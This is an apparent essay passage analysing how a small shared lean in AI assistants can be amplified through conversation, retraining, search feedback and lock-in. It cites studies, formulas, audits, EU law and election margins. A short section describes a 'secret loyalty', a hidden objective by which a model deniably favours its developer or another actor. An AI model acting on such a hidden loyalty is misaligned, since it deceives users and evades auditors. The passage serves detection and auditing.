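The strength of the pull is 1−m. Suppose m is 0.9 and ν is 60 on the bypass scale. A resident at 50 then appears to be at 51, one at 30 appears to be at 33, and one at 80 appears to be at 78. If the town's average is 50, the editor makes the average post 1 point too favourable.

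If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the town's average follows a simple rule:

next average = λ × original average + (1−λ) × (m × current average + (1−m) × ν)

With λ = 0.3, residents who start at an average of 50 read posts that average 51, and move to 50.7. Their new posts average 51.6 after editing, which brings the town to 51.1. Each round adds less than the one before, and the average settles at 51.9. Setting the next average equal to the current one gives the final shift for any values. Dividing that by the editor's one-time shift, (1−m) × (ν − original average), gives

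amplification factor = (1−λ) / (λ + (1−λ)(1−m))

The table shows this calculation for three towns that start at 50. In each, the editor initially adds 1 point to the average post.

| Stubbornness λ | m | ν | Amplification factor | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 60 | 1.9 | 51.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 70 | 6.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 60 | 0.6 | 50.6 |

In the most stubborn town, the final shift is smaller than the lean in the posts. When m is 0.9, the two are equal at a stubbornness of about 0.47. The second town moves furthest partly because its residents are easily swayed and partly because its editor pulls weakly towards a distant point. A strong pull towards a nearby point could add the same 1 point at first, but the average can never go past the point it is pulled towards, ν, so it could not move as far.

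Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the editor to an invisible neighbour whose opinion never changes. A popular news source such as Fox News could have the same effect. If residents used editors that pulled equally hard towards different points, the differences would cancel before conversation could amplify them, and only the average of those points would affect the town's average.

Conversation therefore multiplies any remaining shared lean, whether it came from people or from a model. If human advice spread through the town in the same way, conversation would multiply the lean by the same factor in both cases, which would change how much a lean of a given size matters but not which town was further from neutral.

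### Where the figure of 8.9 comes from

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on part of the Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They used a curve estimated from Gemma's edits instead of a constant pull. For posts about abortion, the final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-time shift.

That is the highest value among many simulated populations, which differed in stubbornness and initial opinions. The shift grew as users became less stubborn. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the model favoured the slightly smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

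In these runs, 60 percent of users let the same model edit everything they posted for 100 rounds. Nobody got news from outside the network, and nobody followed or unfollowed anyone. Real users let a model edit only some of their posts, and they hear about the bypass from many sources that no model has edited. But the simulation also assumes that authors aren't influenced by their own edited posts. The experiments with biased writing suggestions found that they can be, which would add to the shift.

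Experiments with people support the original equation, but nobody has measured the amplification factor on a platform where an AI edits posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users. Until someone does one, the factor for an actual population could be well above 1 or somewhat below it.

### From one model to the next

Retraining is a slower process, because each round requires a new model. As an illustration, suppose that a share s of one model's lean carries over into its successor, and that each round of training also adds a fresh lean of δ:

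next model's lean = s × current model's lean + δ

The first model has a lean of δ, the second has δ + sδ, and the third has δ + sδ + s²δ. If s is below 1, the lean approaches δ/(1−s).

If δ is 1 point and s is 0.3, successive models lean by 1, 1.3 and 1.39 points, and the lean levels off at about 1.4. If s is 0.9, the lean goes from 1 to 1.9 to 2.7 and approaches 10, reaching 6.5 by the tenth model. If s is 1 or more, the lean grows without limit.

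Nobody has measured s for the commercial assistants. It depends on how much of the training text comes from AI, and on how much of that text's lean a new model picks up.

### How much of the web AI writes

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from a public web archive. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

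*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of English-language pages collected in July 2026. Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, and the share was 35 percent among pages published since its release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), had already found about the same share among websites published in mid-2025. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a higher estimate from the company Graphite, that AI has written about half of new articles since November 2024.

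The estimates of 24 and 10 percent for all pages are far apart even though both teams used the same detector. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for both detectors' errors, including missed AI text, which may explain some of the gap. All these studies except Graphite's explicitly count text that a person wrote and AI then edited. That is appropriate here because AI editing can add a lean too.

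AI text is less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages from the most linked sites, such as WordPress and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent of pages from the least linked, which include a rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service. Bestvater and colleagues found it on only about 1 percent of pages from American universities and government bodies. A developer that trains mainly on well-known sites will therefore use less AI text.

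Suppose a third of the training text comes from the previous model, the rest has no lean, and the new model takes on the average lean of all of it. Then s is one third, and the lean settles at 1.5δ. If the people who wrote the rest had absorbed a fifth of the previous model's lean, s would rise to about 0.47 and the lean would settle at 1.9δ. These increases are modest, but they would grow if AI's share of new text kept rising and developers did nothing to offset it.

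Dolezal and colleagues found one lean in AI text that any new model could pick up. Websites with AI text scored about twice as high as other websites on a measure of positive sentiment. This fits the general push towards approval in Gemma's edits. The AI sites were also more similar to one another in meaning. The researchers found no significant sign that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate.

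They expect AI text to affect the first stage of training more than post-training, which mostly uses newly made data. Much of the Olmo model's penalty against older job candidates came from post-training. A lean of this kind would then belong to δ, because each new model would acquire it anew instead of inheriting it from earlier models.

### Model collapse

Researchers have mostly studied retraining because of a different danger, *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information. Rare words, facts and opinions tend to disappear early, and in severe cases the output stops resembling the original text.

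Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* explains this with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is a 16 percent chance of never rolling a 2. If that happens and you make a new die that matches the ten results, it can never land on 2, and neither can any later die copied from it. A model that learns from a limited sample of another model's text can lose an uncommon opinion in the same way.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on AI output. But developers can keep their older text. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, cite two studies in which collapse did not occur when the researchers kept the existing data and added each model's output to it. Adding data this way is closer to how the web works, since many old pages stay online.

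*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes, however, that keeping old data prevents collapse only under further mathematical conditions. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns a type of model common in image generation, cites results ranging from serious damage by a small amount of AI-generated data to no collapse.

Human text also reduces s in the recursion, so it limits a lean as well as collapse. The two problems are otherwise separate. A model could lose the rarest opinions on both sides of the bypass debate and still be neutral on average, or keep every opinion and give one side slightly too much weight.

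Studies differ on whether leans grow in retraining. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) cites an experiment in which a political bias grew when the 2019 model GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on political articles it had written. The paper itself covers more traits and much larger models, and reports that repeated rounds of finetuning mostly had no further effect. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that social biases grew in language models trained on biographies that earlier models had written.

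A lean would be a concern even if it stayed the same. If a model trained only on its own output reproduces its lean exactly (s = 1), any new lean adds permanently to the old one.

### When AI text returns through search

Assistants that search the web can read AI-written text soon after it appears, without retraining. Wang and colleagues simulated this with small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models shared a collection of texts that began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, each model read half the collection and added a one-sentence forecast for Bitcoin.

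At first the three forecasts differed. Meta's model expected a stable price around $30,000, while DeepSeek's expected large companies to adopt the currency. After 60 rounds, AI had written about nine tenths of the collection and the forecasts were almost identical. If something similar happened on the web, rival companies' models would lose some of the differences that let their leans cancel out. But the simulation covered a single question, and nobody added human posts after the start.

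Graphite ran a larger test with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers asked questions such as who the best streamers on Twitch are, turned one of the model's answers into an article, added it to the model's sources, and asked again. They counted the answers as collapsed when all ten in a round listed the same names or, for questions that didn't ask for a list, paraphrased one another. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 percent ended in collapse.

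In one set of list questions, the share with collapsed answers rose from 3 to 23 percent after the model read a single article based on its own answer. GPT-5.2 cited such articles 39 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for other AI-written pages and 7 percent for human-written ones. The preference remained when Graphite compared only sources of similar quality.

Such articles could already be common. According to an AI detector, 42.7 percent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Graphite's questions in June 2026 contained AI text, up from 38.9 percent in January. In the simulations, however, collapse began only when the model read articles based on its own answers; the original AI-written pages did not cause it. Like Wang and colleagues, Graphite added no new human pages, which probably made collapse more likely than on the real web.

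When Graphite repeated the simulation for the Twitch question, different streamers were left at the end each time, so the final list depended partly on luck. On the real web the process would run only once, and everyone who asked would get the resulting list. Random variation between answers, which would normally average out over many users, could then become a shared lean.

### Biases that grow between people and AI

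A model that learns from people may amplify their biases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot had 50 participants each judge whether 100 sets of faces were more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

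A new group of participants began with no overall bias. They gave their own answer to each set before seeing the program's, so they could not copy it. By the last of six blocks of trials, they answered "more sad" 61 percent of the time. A human bias of 3 points had become 15 points in the program and then 11 points in the new participants.

The bias did not grow when people took the program's place. Participants who learned from the first group's answers said "more sad" 55 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. People who then saw those participants' answers did not become more biased. Both the answers and their stated source mattered. The share of "more sad" answers in the last block reached only 55 percent both when Glickman and Sharot told participants that the program was another person and when they presented human answers as coming from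 an AI.

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were unreliable. The first group was right only 63 percent of the time. When the researchers trained the program on correct answers with a bias of 3 points added, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53 percent of them "more sad", its answer was always "more sad". Random answers contain no other pattern to learn, so the best strategy is always to give the more common answer, which matches 53 percent of them.

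If s is the ratio of the program's bias to the bias in its training data, s was about 5 for the participants' answers. That figure probably doesn't apply to language models, which pick their words partly at random. A language model that had learned a 53–47 split could reproduce it by giving the less common answer 47 percent of the time. But post-training with a reward model could exaggerate a small preference, much as the program did.

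Glickman and Sharot did not train a second program on the 61 percent group's responses, so they didn't show that the bias keeps growing. They also did not test how long it lasted. In another experiment, they asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85 percent of the pictures showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

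People can also learn to be more accurate from a program. When estimating how many dots were moving to the right, participants who worked with an accurate program reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Biases don't always grow. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports both amplification and reversal of stereotypes when people work with generative AI.

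### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of loop could lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI and N−1 people estimate the same quantity, such as how much traffic a bypass would remove. Each person keeps collecting independent evidence. The AI combines everyone's current estimates, and each person then combines the AI's answer with their own evidence.

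People treat the AI's answer as independent even when it already contains their own opinion. If a resident tells the AI that traffic will fall and later hears the same from it, the resident counts one piece of evidence twice. The AI is then retrained on the resident's increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

Let a be the weight that the AI gives to each person's estimate, and h the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. One unit of confidence that the AI sends out comes back to it as (N−1) × a × h units. If this product is 0.9, the echo shrinks to 0.81 and then 0.73, while the independent evidence keeps accumulating, and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is 1.1, the echo grows exponentially and swamps any new evidence. The threshold is therefore

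(N−1) × a × h = 1

With 100 people and one AI, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. In numerical simulations by Qiu and colleagues, the group found the true value when the product was 0.9 but settled on a false one in every run when the product was 1.1.

An assistant with millions of users may not be far above the threshold, because people give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, as Qiu and colleagues point out. If the AI gives all its users together only as much weight as a single opinion, the product equals h, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. In the theorem, "false" means only that the group will not reach the exact true value, so a large group that pools a lot of early evidence could lock in an estimate that is very nearly right.

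The mathematical model starts with no lean. It locks in early random error, much as the Twitch simulations did. A consistent lean in the AI's answers would be an additional source of error.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in ordinary language, with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing members of the public. Each started with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum on a topic such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the 100 copies then revised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from near the middle to about 0.9 out of 1.

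These simulated people were told how much to trust the summary and never received new evidence. They were also copies of one model, so some of the movement could reflect that model's own lean or its tendency to agree. Real people would bring more varied experience to the discussion.

### What the chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over roughly a year. If the loop exists, the ideas in users' own messages should become less varied over time, and variety should fall faster after a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. The researchers grouped the concepts in the messages into a tree and measured how far apart those concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

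Over the long term, variety on these subjects fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The results for new versions were more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates with data, although other measures gave less clear results for one of them.

Users who joined or left the site could have caused these changes, so the researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users. After updates, these users' messages became less varied on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

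Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why variety fell. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent human data, and people may have started using it for different things. A fall in variety also doesn't show whether opinions moved in a particular direction. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their own users, since the companies have far more data and can control which version each person gets.

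## Whether a shared lean can be chosen, detected and corrected

A company that controls which version of a model people get can also choose which way the model leans. If a town relies on that model, a single change is enough to tilt the advice everyone gets. Tilting the advice in a town with hundreds of human advisers would require winning them over one by one, and any of them could refuse or go to the newspaper. The owner of a news channel has some of the same power as the company.

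### One line of instructions

Companies usually give a model standing instructions, which it receives along with every user's question. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that such instructions can change the size and even the direction of a lean. They added a political viewpoint to the instructions for the models that edited social media posts. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the models' push in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

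The researchers also audited instructions in real use. On the social network X, the "Explain this post" feature uses the AI model Grok to add context to posts. The researchers chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice, each from a different account. They had Grok explain each post five times under the instructions that X publishes. Each explanation contained three one-sentence claims, and another model sorted the 1,170 claims into pro-life, pro-choice and neutral.

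When a post was pro-choice, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported it and 10 percent opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4 percent opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the difference between the two rates of support the *support bias* and estimate it at 24 percentage points in favour of pro-life posts, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38 points.

X's instructions include four guidelines for a good explanation, and the researchers repeated the test leaving out one at a time. Most of the bias came from the third, which begins "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about unpopular opinions.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it the bias was no longer statistically significant. X uses the same guidelines for posts on any subject, so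 whoever wrote this one may not have had abortion in mind.

Most of this lean came from one edit, and another could remove it for every user. However, the audit covered only one topic and used posts from 2016. Some lean may also have remained without the guideline, because an audit of 78 posts could easily miss a lean of several points.

Outsiders could find the responsible line because X publishes its instructions. A lean that comes from training is harder to trace unless the developer publishes versions of the model from several stages of training, as Olmo's developer does.

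### A lean that nobody admits to

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden objective that makes a model favour a particular actor, such as its developer, a government or a company. A user might catch the model lying for that actor, but favouritism is much easier to deny when it shows up in judgment calls that are reasonable.

Suppose an assistant secretly favours the firm that hopes to build the bypass. A resident asks for the three most important considerations, and a fair adviser might mention any of ten, five for the road and five against. If a fair adviser had no preference among the ten, half of its lists would contain more points for the road than against it. For the assistant, the figure is 55 percent. A fair adviser could have written any of the assistant's lists, so the developer can defend each one on its merits, and the lean can be detected only from the proportion over many answers.

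Even that proportion doesn't show whether anyone intended the lean. A guideline written for another purpose, like the one in Grok's instructions, could produce the same proportion. To prove a secret loyalty, investigators would also need evidence about how the developer made the model.

### How many answers a test needs

An auditor can use a standard statistical method to work out how many answers would reveal such a lean. The auditor collects n independent answers and calculates the share that favour the road. If the assistant is neutral, that share has an expected value of one half and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n.

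The auditor needs a rule that rarely accuses a neutral assistant. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard deviations in either direction, a neutral assistant fails the test 5 percent of the time. The test should also catch a real lean most of the time. For an 80 percent chance of doing so, the true departure from one half, δ, has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n = 1.4/√n

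Solving for n gives

n = 1.96/δ²

(The 1.96 here is 1.4 squared and matches the threshold only by coincidence.) Detecting a lean one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many answers.

| Share of answers favouring one side | Departure δ | Answers needed | Time for a user who asks ten such questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 20 days |
| 55% | 0.05 | 784 | 11 weeks |
| 51% | 0.01 | 19,600 | 5 years |
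| 50.5% | 0.005 | 78,400 | 21 years |

The provider of a popular assistant sees 78,400 answers on each of many subjects, whereas no resident will ask about the bypass that many times. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put the number of users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. If one in 2,000 of them asked it about the same issue, OpenAI would have almost 80,000 answers to examine.

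An auditor needs fewer answers if they score how far each one leans instead of only counting which side it favours. If the scores on the 100-point bypass scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, 784 answers are enough to detect an average lean of 1 point. This assumes the scoring itself has no lean.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to similar questions often aren't. If the 1,170 claims in the Grok audit had been independent, the margin of error for the support bias would have been about 0.06. It was about 0.15, roughly what 170 independent claims would give, because claims about the same post tend to resemble each other. An auditor who wants to know whether a model leans politically in general therefore learns more by asking about new issues than by asking about the same ones again.

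However, combining issues can hide a lean, just as pymetrics' reassuring overall figures hid adverse impact at particular employers. A model that favours one party on taxes and the other on policing may show no lean on average. To rule that out, the auditor needs a large enough sample for each issue.

### Choosing the neutral point

An even split is a sensible reference only if a fair adviser's answers would also split evenly. If the evidence favours the bypass, an assistant that supports it in half its answers leans against it. On a contested question, some people may want the assistant to follow expert opinion, while others want it to give both sides equal space. If the two standards differ by 5 points, collecting more answers won't settle whether the assistant leans by half a point.

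The Grok audit treats equal support for both sides' posts as neutral, but the pro-life posts in the sample might have contained more claims that Grok could find support for. That wouldn't affect the result for the third guideline, because the researchers compared Grok's claims about the same posts with and without the guideline.

A provider can use the same approach whenever it updates a model, by putting the same questions to the old and new versions. It doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would be, but it needs more data because both versions' answers vary by chance. Detecting a difference of δ takes about 3.92/δ² independent answers from each version, which is 1,568 for 5 percentage points and 156,800 for half a percentage point. This method can reveal a lean that an update introduces, but it can't show whether the old version was neutral.

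### Correcting a lean in the model itself

Ensembles remove only the leans that differ between the models they combine, so developers have to correct the rest in the models themselves. If a lean comes from a guideline, deleting the guideline takes almost no work. If it comes from training, the developer can retrain the model or add an instruction to counter the lean, but the correction can be only as precise as the measurement. Even with 78,400 answers, the measured share has a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points, so a correction based on it could leave a lean of that size in the answers every user gets.

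In the manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel proposes that firms add randomness to their decisions. She argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than move it to other people. She and Shomik Jain have also argued for randomness in allocating scarce goods more generally.

If each of the three lenders in the earlier example approved one in five refused applicants at random, the ten people their shared program wrongly refused would each have a 49 percent chance of getting at least one loan. But so would every refused applicant who would default, and the lenders would bear those losses. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a monoculture can include randomness, so the lenders wouldn't need separate programs.

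Randomness gives an individual another chance, but it doesn't remove a lean. If a program scores women 1 point too low, adding random points to everyone's score leaves the average gap at 1 point.

### Training on more varied preferences

A developer could instead change what the model learns from people's ratings. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly from Meta, first measured how far models' answers differ from the ones people want. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests such as travel recommendations, participants chose between more religious and traditional answers and more secular ones, or between answers that emphasized personal freedom and answers that emphasized economic and physical security.

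People's preferences varied widely within every country, with the average near the balanced answers. In English, all 21 models tested leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. The models' range covered only 41 percent of people's preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama model, so it may exaggerate the mismatch between people and models.

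Ordinary post-training has trouble correcting this because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the options are secular, a religious rater's choice can't teach the model to offer answers that draw on faith.

Making the model pick its words more randomly did not reliably help. On average, only 15 percent of the sets of four answers that models produced this way contained a traditional answer, and 30 percent contained one that stressed security. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, without naming any particular values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

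Training on these more varied sets made models better at learning each of the four kinds of preference. One model asked to write varied answers provided better training data than 21 models sampled independently. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

Collecting that many human judgments is expensive, and someone still has to choose which values the answers should cover. People may also prefer a wrong answer, so popularity is a poor reference for questions of fact. The experiments show that a developer can train a model towards any of the four values, but they don't establish which default the developer should choose. Users who all get the same default also share any lean that remains in it.

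### Giving each user a different answer

Zhang and colleagues mention personalisation as one use for such data. An assistant could give the religious user an answer about faith and the other user a secular answer. If such answers pushed people in opposite directions, their effects would partly cancel out in a vote.

The drawback is that users hear fewer opposing arguments. A resident who already supports the bypass may get more reasons to support it. The company also has to learn about its users' values, which may mean storing sensitive information. An outside auditor with a new account wouldn't see the answers that long-standing users get, so a lean would be harder to measure.

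Personalisation may not remove the shared lean. If an assistant tries to match two residents' views at 30 and 70 but gives them answers at 31 and 71, the average answer is still 1 point too high. All six models in *Advising or Convincing?* tilted tailored advice in this way.

### What EU law requires

European Union law requires some companies to look for bias, but it has no clear rule against a small lean in an assistant's ordinary answers. The main provision appears in the European Commission's *Article 10*, part of the EU's AI Act, and applies to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applications among these systems. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

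The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later inputs.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's October 2026 timeline, *AI Act*, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October standards bodies had published only one of them.

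A general-purpose assistant usually falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that these rules cover systems intended to influence an election or people's votes, but an accidental lean doesn't meet that condition. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that biased edits to users' posts would qualify. They describe the Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

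*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act in July. Providers of any AI system or model may now process sensitive personal data, such as information about race, if they strictly need it to find and correct certain harmful biases. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The regulation states that it doesn't require the other providers to look for bias.

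Another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), may be more useful for addressing political leans. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

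The DSA covers risks to public debate and elections, so an auditor could reasonably test for a political lean. But Tsirtsis and colleagues think it is unclear whether judges would count a biased edit as such a risk, since nobody has shown that these edits change votes. Enforcement is also uncertain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks what regulators can achieve with more contested content if they can't enforce the law when Grok generates sexual images of children.

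With access to data, outside researchers could collect enough real answers to measure a small lean. But Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that all the platforms had withdrawn from a commitment to fund an independent body to help researchers get such access.

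## When a small lean has a large effect, in numbers

Even an auditor who could measure a model's lean exactly would still have to work out whether it changes anything. When an outcome depends on a population's average opinion, the estimate multiplies four quantities:

population shift = lean × reach × uptake × amplification factor

Suppose the model leans 1 point in favour of the bypass, half the town consults it, users absorb a fifth of the lean, and conversation multiplies the result by 1.9. Average support then moves by 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.9, or about 0.2 points. A shift that small changes the outcome only if the town was almost evenly divided.

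### A close election

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, but only 10 percent to decide who to vote for.

If AI moved the opinions of that 21 percent by 1 point on average, the whole population would move by about 0.2 points. Given the poll's margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, the shift would be between 0.18 and 0.24 points.

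The shift can be compared with real margins if it is treated, for now, as a share of the vote. Each vote that switches sides changes the gap by two, so a shift has to exceed half the winner's margin to reverse a result. The last column below gives the shift needed among AI users if they make up 21 percent of voters, as in the poll. All figures are in percentage points.

| Contest | Winner's margin | Shift that reverses it | Shift needed among AI users |
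|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Michigan, president, 2016 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Georgia, president, 2020 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Wisconsin, president, 2024 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| UK referendum on leaving the EU, 2016 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

A shift of 0.2 points would have reversed the first three results but not the other two. Of those three, only Florida decided the presidency by itself.

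In a year with many contests, a shared lean has many chances to change a result. If margins in the 435 US House seats were spread evenly from a 40-point win for one party to a 40-point win for the other, a 0.2-point shift would flip about two seats, both to the same party. Republicans won the House in 2024 by 220 seats to 215, so flipping three of their seats would have given Democrats control. Varied human advice also flips close seats, but some of those flips offset each other.

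However, a 1-point shift in opinion changes a resident's vote only if it moves them across the line between voting no and voting yes. If that line is at 50 and opinions follow a bell curve centred there with a standard deviation of 20, about 2 percent of residents fall in each 1-point interval near the line, so the shift changes about 2 percent of the votes. If instead 90 percent of residents hold firm views far from 50 and the other 10 percent are spread evenly between 40 and 60, the same shift changes only half a percent of the votes.

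A shift of 0.2 points in average opinion could therefore move the vote by 0.4 points in a town where residents haven't made up their minds about a road, and by 0.1 points in one where they have. A US presidential election is probably more like the second town, because so many voters are loyal to a party.

The other quantities are even less certain. Spiro's estimate of uptake among forecasters was 0.023, and full uptake would be 1. The worked examples of conversation gave amplification factors from 0.6 to 6.2. Even with a narrower amplification range of 0.6 to 1.9, and a reach of 10 to 21 percent, a 1-point lean could move average opinion by anything from about 0.001 to 0.4 points, nearly a 300-fold range. The formula is therefore much better for ruling out an effect when the margin is wide than for predicting one when it is narrow.

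### People at the extremes

Some outcomes depend on a few people far from the average, such as the residents who oppose the bypass strongly enough to block the diggers. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose studied a similar problem in medicine. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) separated the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of its rate in a population. *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* states that the many people at small or moderate risk may account for more cases than the few at high risk. Rose therefore preferred lowering the whole population's risk slightly to treating only the people at highest risk.

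The same arithmetic applies to a lean. The table gives the effect of moving a whole bell curve up by 0.1 standard deviations.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations above the old average | Share above it before | Share above it after | Proportional increase | Extra people per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 8% | 3,983 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 16% | 2,540 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 26% | 597 |
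| 3 | 0.13% | 0.19% | 38% | 52 |

Further out, the proportional increase grows but the number of extra people shrinks. A small lean can matter if those few people have a disproportionate effect, as a violent fringe or a handful of large donors might.

In the bypass town, where the standard deviation is 20, a 1-point lean is only 0.05 standard deviations. It raises the number of residents at 90 or above from 23 to 26 in a thousand and lowers the number at 10 or below from 23 to 20.

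Varied human advice leaves more people with extreme views than a single model's shared lean does. Suppose each resident's own adviser adds an independent push with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average doesn't move, but the spread of opinion widens from 20 points to 22.4 (the square root of 20² + 10²), which puts about 37 residents in a thousand at 90 or above and another 37 at 10 or below. Unlike varied advice, the single model's lean makes one extreme larger than the other.

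All this assumes that the people at the extremes move along with everyone else. Rose had some evidence for that in medicine. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, describe how he and his colleagues compared average levels of risk factors for heart disease with the share of people who had extreme levels, using data from 52 centres in 32 countries. Centres with higher averages also had a larger share of people at extreme levels. But Penman and Johnson doubt that shifting the whole population is the best way to prevent obesity, and as their title suggests, a distribution can change shape as well as position. Residents who already feel strongly about the road may ignore the model, in which case the average moves but the extremes don't.

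Rose also pointed out that if everyone in a population is exposed to a cause of disease, comparing its members will reveal only who is most susceptible, not the cause. If every resident of a town consults the same model, researchers who compare residents will have the same trouble finding the model's lean. They would need to compare the town with one that doesn't have the model, or with records from before the model arrived.

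### The same lean at every stage

A lean can also accumulate when one person passes through a series of decisions. In *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation* (1996), Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich simulated promotions in a company with eight levels, from 500 jobs at the bottom to 10 at the top. Men and women started in equal numbers and performed equally well, but the men's ratings included a small bonus. Women ended up with 35 percent of the top jobs when sex accounted for 1 percent of the variation in ratings, and 29 percent when it accounted for 5 percent.

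A simpler version shows how this happens. Suppose half the staff win promotion at each of seven stages, and a bias gives men an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations, half as large as the smaller bonus in the simulation. At each stage, 52 percent of men and 48 percent of women pass. If those rates hold throughout, a woman's chance of reaching the top is (48/52)⁷, or about 0.57, times a man's, and women get 36 percent of the top jobs.

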